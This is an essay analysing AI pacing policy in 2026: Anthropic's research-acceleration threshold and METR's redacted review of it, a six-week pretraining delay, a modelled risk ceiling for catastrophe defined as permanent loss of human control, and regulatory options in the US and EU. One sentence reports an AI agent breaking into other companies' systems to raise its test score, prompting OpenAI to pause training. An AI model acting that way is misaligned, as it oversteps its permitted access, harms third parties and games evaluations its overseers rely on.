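Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, because of the danger from less careful rivals. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic unsafe cite this decision, according to The Next Web. Their criticism has some merit, because a company is most tempted to carry on when a rival is close. But in the race models, a promise to stop alone is also the one a company has least reason to keep, so the old commitment may have offered less protection than it seemed to.

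One of the remaining thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make capabilities improve faster than people can test and control them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for meeting this threshold. First, Anthropic must observe or expect that capabilities are improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI's help rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

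In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

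METR also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating the question directly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

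At about the same time, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks the findings show that the company had already crossed the threshold.

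### Whether the threshold could be measured

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. A threshold of 2 is well inside that range, so whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic crossed it by August at the latest if the rule applies as soon as a doubling is plausible, but has not crossed it yet if a doubling must be nearly certain. A company that publishes a numerical threshold without saying how sure it must be that the threshold has been crossed leaves much of the decision for later.

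The choice of what to measure matters at least as much. Capabilities grow through better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, progress in methods has to speed up by a factor of 2.5 to 3 for overall progress to double, by Cotra's estimate. Better methods in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the effect, she estimates that labour has to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9 at the start, rising to perhaps 10 by now because researchers make the easy discoveries first.

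Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. If Cotra is right, the company could truthfully have reported in the same month that its researchers were working several times as fast and that progress was not quite twice as fast. A threshold of 2 for researchers' labour would have applied much earlier.

Outsiders could not have determined from public information whether AI progress was accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration becomes clear once analysts include internal models. It may also become harder to track, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder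 to measure.

Anthropic gave METR unusual access but kept the right to redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That is a real countervailing risk, because a full account of how one company doubled its pace might help its rivals do the same. But the redactions also mean that the public has to take the most important part of the argument on trust. The public would still have to do so if a government evaluator could read everything but publish only a conclusion, though the company could not then choose what the evaluator left out.

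Outside reviews have found mistakes that AI companies missed. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

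Other reviews had a narrower scope. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's own internal report as evidence, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and states that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. A reader who sees that an outside body tested a model could easily assume that the tests verified compliance.

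The successful adaptive regulation programmes separated the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. Anthropic itself wrote the threshold, collected the data, decided how much of it others could publish, and announced when it had crossed the threshold. METR's involvement only partly separates these roles, and only for as long as Anthropic allows it.

### The six-week delay

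On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic pushed the start back from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to projects that include alignment.

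Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this is slightly too low. Even so, the effect is small for a delay that sounds long in an industry where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is small because Anthropic has not stopped its research, so its methods can keep improving during the delay.

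This means the delay does little to slow AI, but it also does little to postpone the benefits. In the break-even calculation for people alive today, delaying all of AI's medical benefits by six weeks was worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.09 percentage points. If the benefits arrive only two and a half days late, the figure falls to about 0.005 points. A hundred more people working on security and alignment for six weeks could plausibly achieve that. The delay's stated purpose was to improve the safeguards, so it should be judged on that as well as on how far it postpones the danger.

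Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, Lifland expects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He expects the longer wait to delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days.

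A short wait for every model does more than one long postponement, because the delays accumulate. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even the 60-day version falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might add. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

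No published threshold required the postponement, and Anthropic could have decided against it without breaking a promise. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had criticized earlier temporary slowdowns on the same grounds, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not ad hoc decisions. OpenAI had also stopped without a formal trigger. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), its chief executive said that OpenAI had to pause its own training because an AI agent had broken into other companies' systems to improve its score on a test. Companies do sometimes stop when they are alarmed, but a rival can't plan around a decision it can't predict, and the models of races suggest that restraint depends largely on that predictability.

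### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Gan studies what a more predictable rule would have to achieve. A regulator promises a ceiling on the catastrophe hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. It also promises a deadline, so that no new level of capability arrives more than a certain number of months late, because otherwise a rival might take the lead. It must make both promises without knowing how productive safety research will be.

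His scenario starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The deadline allows another 12 months, for a total of 30.

Without any safety research, use of the final model alone would produce a hazard of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or roughly 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The hazard therefore has to fall 57-fold, which takes about 5.8 halvings. With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months, which is within the 30-month limit. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed (17.2/30), no policy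 could meet both the ceiling and the time limit.

A company can't spend all its time on safety, because it also has to develop the model. Gan therefore proposes learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the company stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then develops them at the original pace, a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so work that would have taken half of the company's computers now takes an eighth, leaving the rest for safety research.

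This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed, which is 21 percent above the minimum that any policy would need. Gan can't say whether another policy would work between that minimum and 69 percent. At 69 percent, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed with the assumed productivity. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, including everything from the first two. If the company instead let customers have most of the spare computing power in the second phase, safety research would have to be 8 percent more productive than assumed.

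The ceiling alone doesn't keep the total risk to 8 percent. A company that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would run a total risk of about 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay does much better because its hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk should therefore set an explicit limit on it, since a monthly limit that sounds strict may allow a great deal of risk over two or three years.

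In the model, an if-then commitment can also take effect too late. The current AI system stays in use during a pause, and if development runs at full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. If the company keeps the usual share of its computing power on safety, a pause lowers the total risk when it starts early but raises it when it starts from about month 16 onwards. By then the current system is already dangerous, and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. A threshold that a system crosses only in the final weeks would start the pause at the worst time, unless the developer also withdrew the system.

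A later pause can be better than an early one. If safety research becomes three times as productive on stronger models, and half of what researchers learn early on becomes useless later, the best time for a year's pause is about month nine. Pausing then instead of at the start reduces the remaining risk modestly, from 30 percent to 27 percent.

All these figures depend on judgments. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the year's lead come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The figure for the productivity of safety research rests on the group's guess, in the same example, that a regime of outside risk assessment would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The numbers show what follows if the group is right, and Gan says they are not estimates.

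Some of the results change a good deal with other inputs. Suppose the deadline allowed six months of delay instead of 12, which would be prudent if a rival were closer. Safety research would then have to be at least 72 percent as productive as assumed, instead of 57 percent, for any policy to work. Suppose instead that the risk at full speed were 25 percent, with the same ceiling and the same productivity. The hazard would have to fall only about 12-fold, which would take about ten and a half months. (Gan lowers the ceiling along with the risk, so his own required productivity does not change.)

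A more basic difficulty is measuring the hazard. METR spent 11 weeks with unusual access on the much simpler question of how fast capabilities were improving, and its estimate still varied by a factor of more than two. In the 2023 project, the sceptics and the worried group differed more than a hundredfold in their estimates of the total risk. Under a ceiling of 1.6 percent a month, assessors drawn from the sceptics would approve almost anything, while assessors from the worried group might halt development for years.

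Gan also examines rules that fix how a company divides its computing power, such as requiring at least 70 percent to serve customers and at least 25 percent to go to published safety research. Inspectors would need to check only what the computers were doing, although companies would have a reason to classify capability research as safety research. Such a rule makes the length of the delay predictable but leaves the risk uncertain. The AI Futures Project prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research over rules that depend on a finding that a model is safe. As long as nobody can measure the hazard well, such limits seem the better choice for a rule that has to work soon.

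### Building capacity and supervising companies

A regulator who can't yet choose a good threshold could prepare to act later. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the staff, legal powers and access to information they would need to regulate well. It assumes that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form this will take, that governments will have to oversee it in some way, and that the necessary institutions take years to build. If these assumptions hold, a government that waits for proof of danger will start building them too late.

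They argue that this costs taxpayers money but hardly slows innovation, which would make it close to a risk-superior move. They conclude that governments should spend almost without limit on it, even if there is a 95 percent chance that a given measure is wasted. They reject setting strict rules in advance because officials are bad at predicting technology. For example, a 1992 American law on home taping became mostly obsolete once people had personal computers.

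The METR episode supports Winter and Bullock's emphasis on information. An agency with its own right to inspect Anthropic's data would not have had to ask what it could publish, and could have compared several companies. But Winter and Bullock consider too narrow a range of downsides. Broad emergency powers over AI could help a government concentrate power or punish a company it dislikes, and those powers might be hard to take back. Their plan also relies on officials acting in time once they see the danger. If progress has doubled in speed, an agency that takes six months to respond will face as much change in that time as it would once have faced in a year.

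In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum (2025) argue for regulating companies sooner but leaving them more freedom. They think AI is too varied and changes too quickly for regulators to know where to put fixed barriers, or guardrails. They propose management-based regulation, which requires each company to identify the risks of its own systems, write a plan to control them, and monitor how well the plan works. The regulator checks the plan and whether the company follows it. American food-safety rules similarly require processors to find the points where contamination could occur and show that they control them.

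Anthropic's policy of thresholds and risk reports already resembles such a plan. Coglianese and Crum compare this kind of regulation to a dog's leash, which protects other people only if somebody holds it. At present, Anthropic oversees its own compliance. Under a law of this type, it could still have chosen how to measure research acceleration, but an agency could have asked why the company set the threshold at 2, how certain it had to be, and why its public and private reports differed.

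Management-based regulation uses the company's knowledge, which is valuable when regulators know less. Its weakness is that a company can faithfully follow a bad plan. Food inspectors can compare plans with the number of people who fall ill, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, so a regulator could approve several useless plans before learning that they didn't work. The regulator would also need experts who could tell a good plan from a bad one. This approach therefore needs much of the capacity that Winter and Bullock want to build, and a government could reasonably adopt it alongside their proposal.

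### Government powers and competition

Governments can already enforce some decisions about frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A fine alone may not deter a company that expects to lose a tenth of its yearly turnover by delaying a release, because a 3 percent fine would cost it less than the delay. Losing access to the European market is a stronger threat, at least for a company with many customers there.

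The American government relies on less formal powers. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

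These events show that a government can stop a leading developer within days, so lack of power is not the main obstacle. But an if-then rule also needs a condition that people know in advance. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so companies can't tell which test result would lead to a withdrawal. They may respond by being careful with every model, or by working harder to stay on good terms with officials.

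Rules about release also miss the danger that Anthropic's threshold is meant to address, which comes from models that a company uses in its own research. A company could comply with a 30-day review and spend those days using the model to build its successor. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that an exemption for research limits the European law in a similar way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would cover internal use. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The government could block internal use as well as public release.

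Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgments. He still prefers officials' judgments to those of companies weighing the risks and benefits of their own products. That seems right even if officials know less, because a company that finds its own model too dangerous loses money and may lose its lead.

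A law would make a threshold binding on every company it covers. That answers Anthropic's reason for giving up its unilateral commitment with respect to domestic competitors, but the law wouldn't bind foreign ones. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement cited in the antitrust suit, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that countries face the same competitive pressure as companies and that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development deliberately.

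Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much a country can do by itself. Amodei thinks halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one, and resume slowly if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

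At the productivity Gan assumes for safety research, meeting the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within 18 months of development and six of delay. If the research is half as productive, it takes more than 34 months, and a country that kept to the ceiling would need at least 16 months of delay. Legislators could then come under pressure to relax a threshold in national law, even if it bound every domestic company, because they would see the foreign rival catching up before the safety work was finished.
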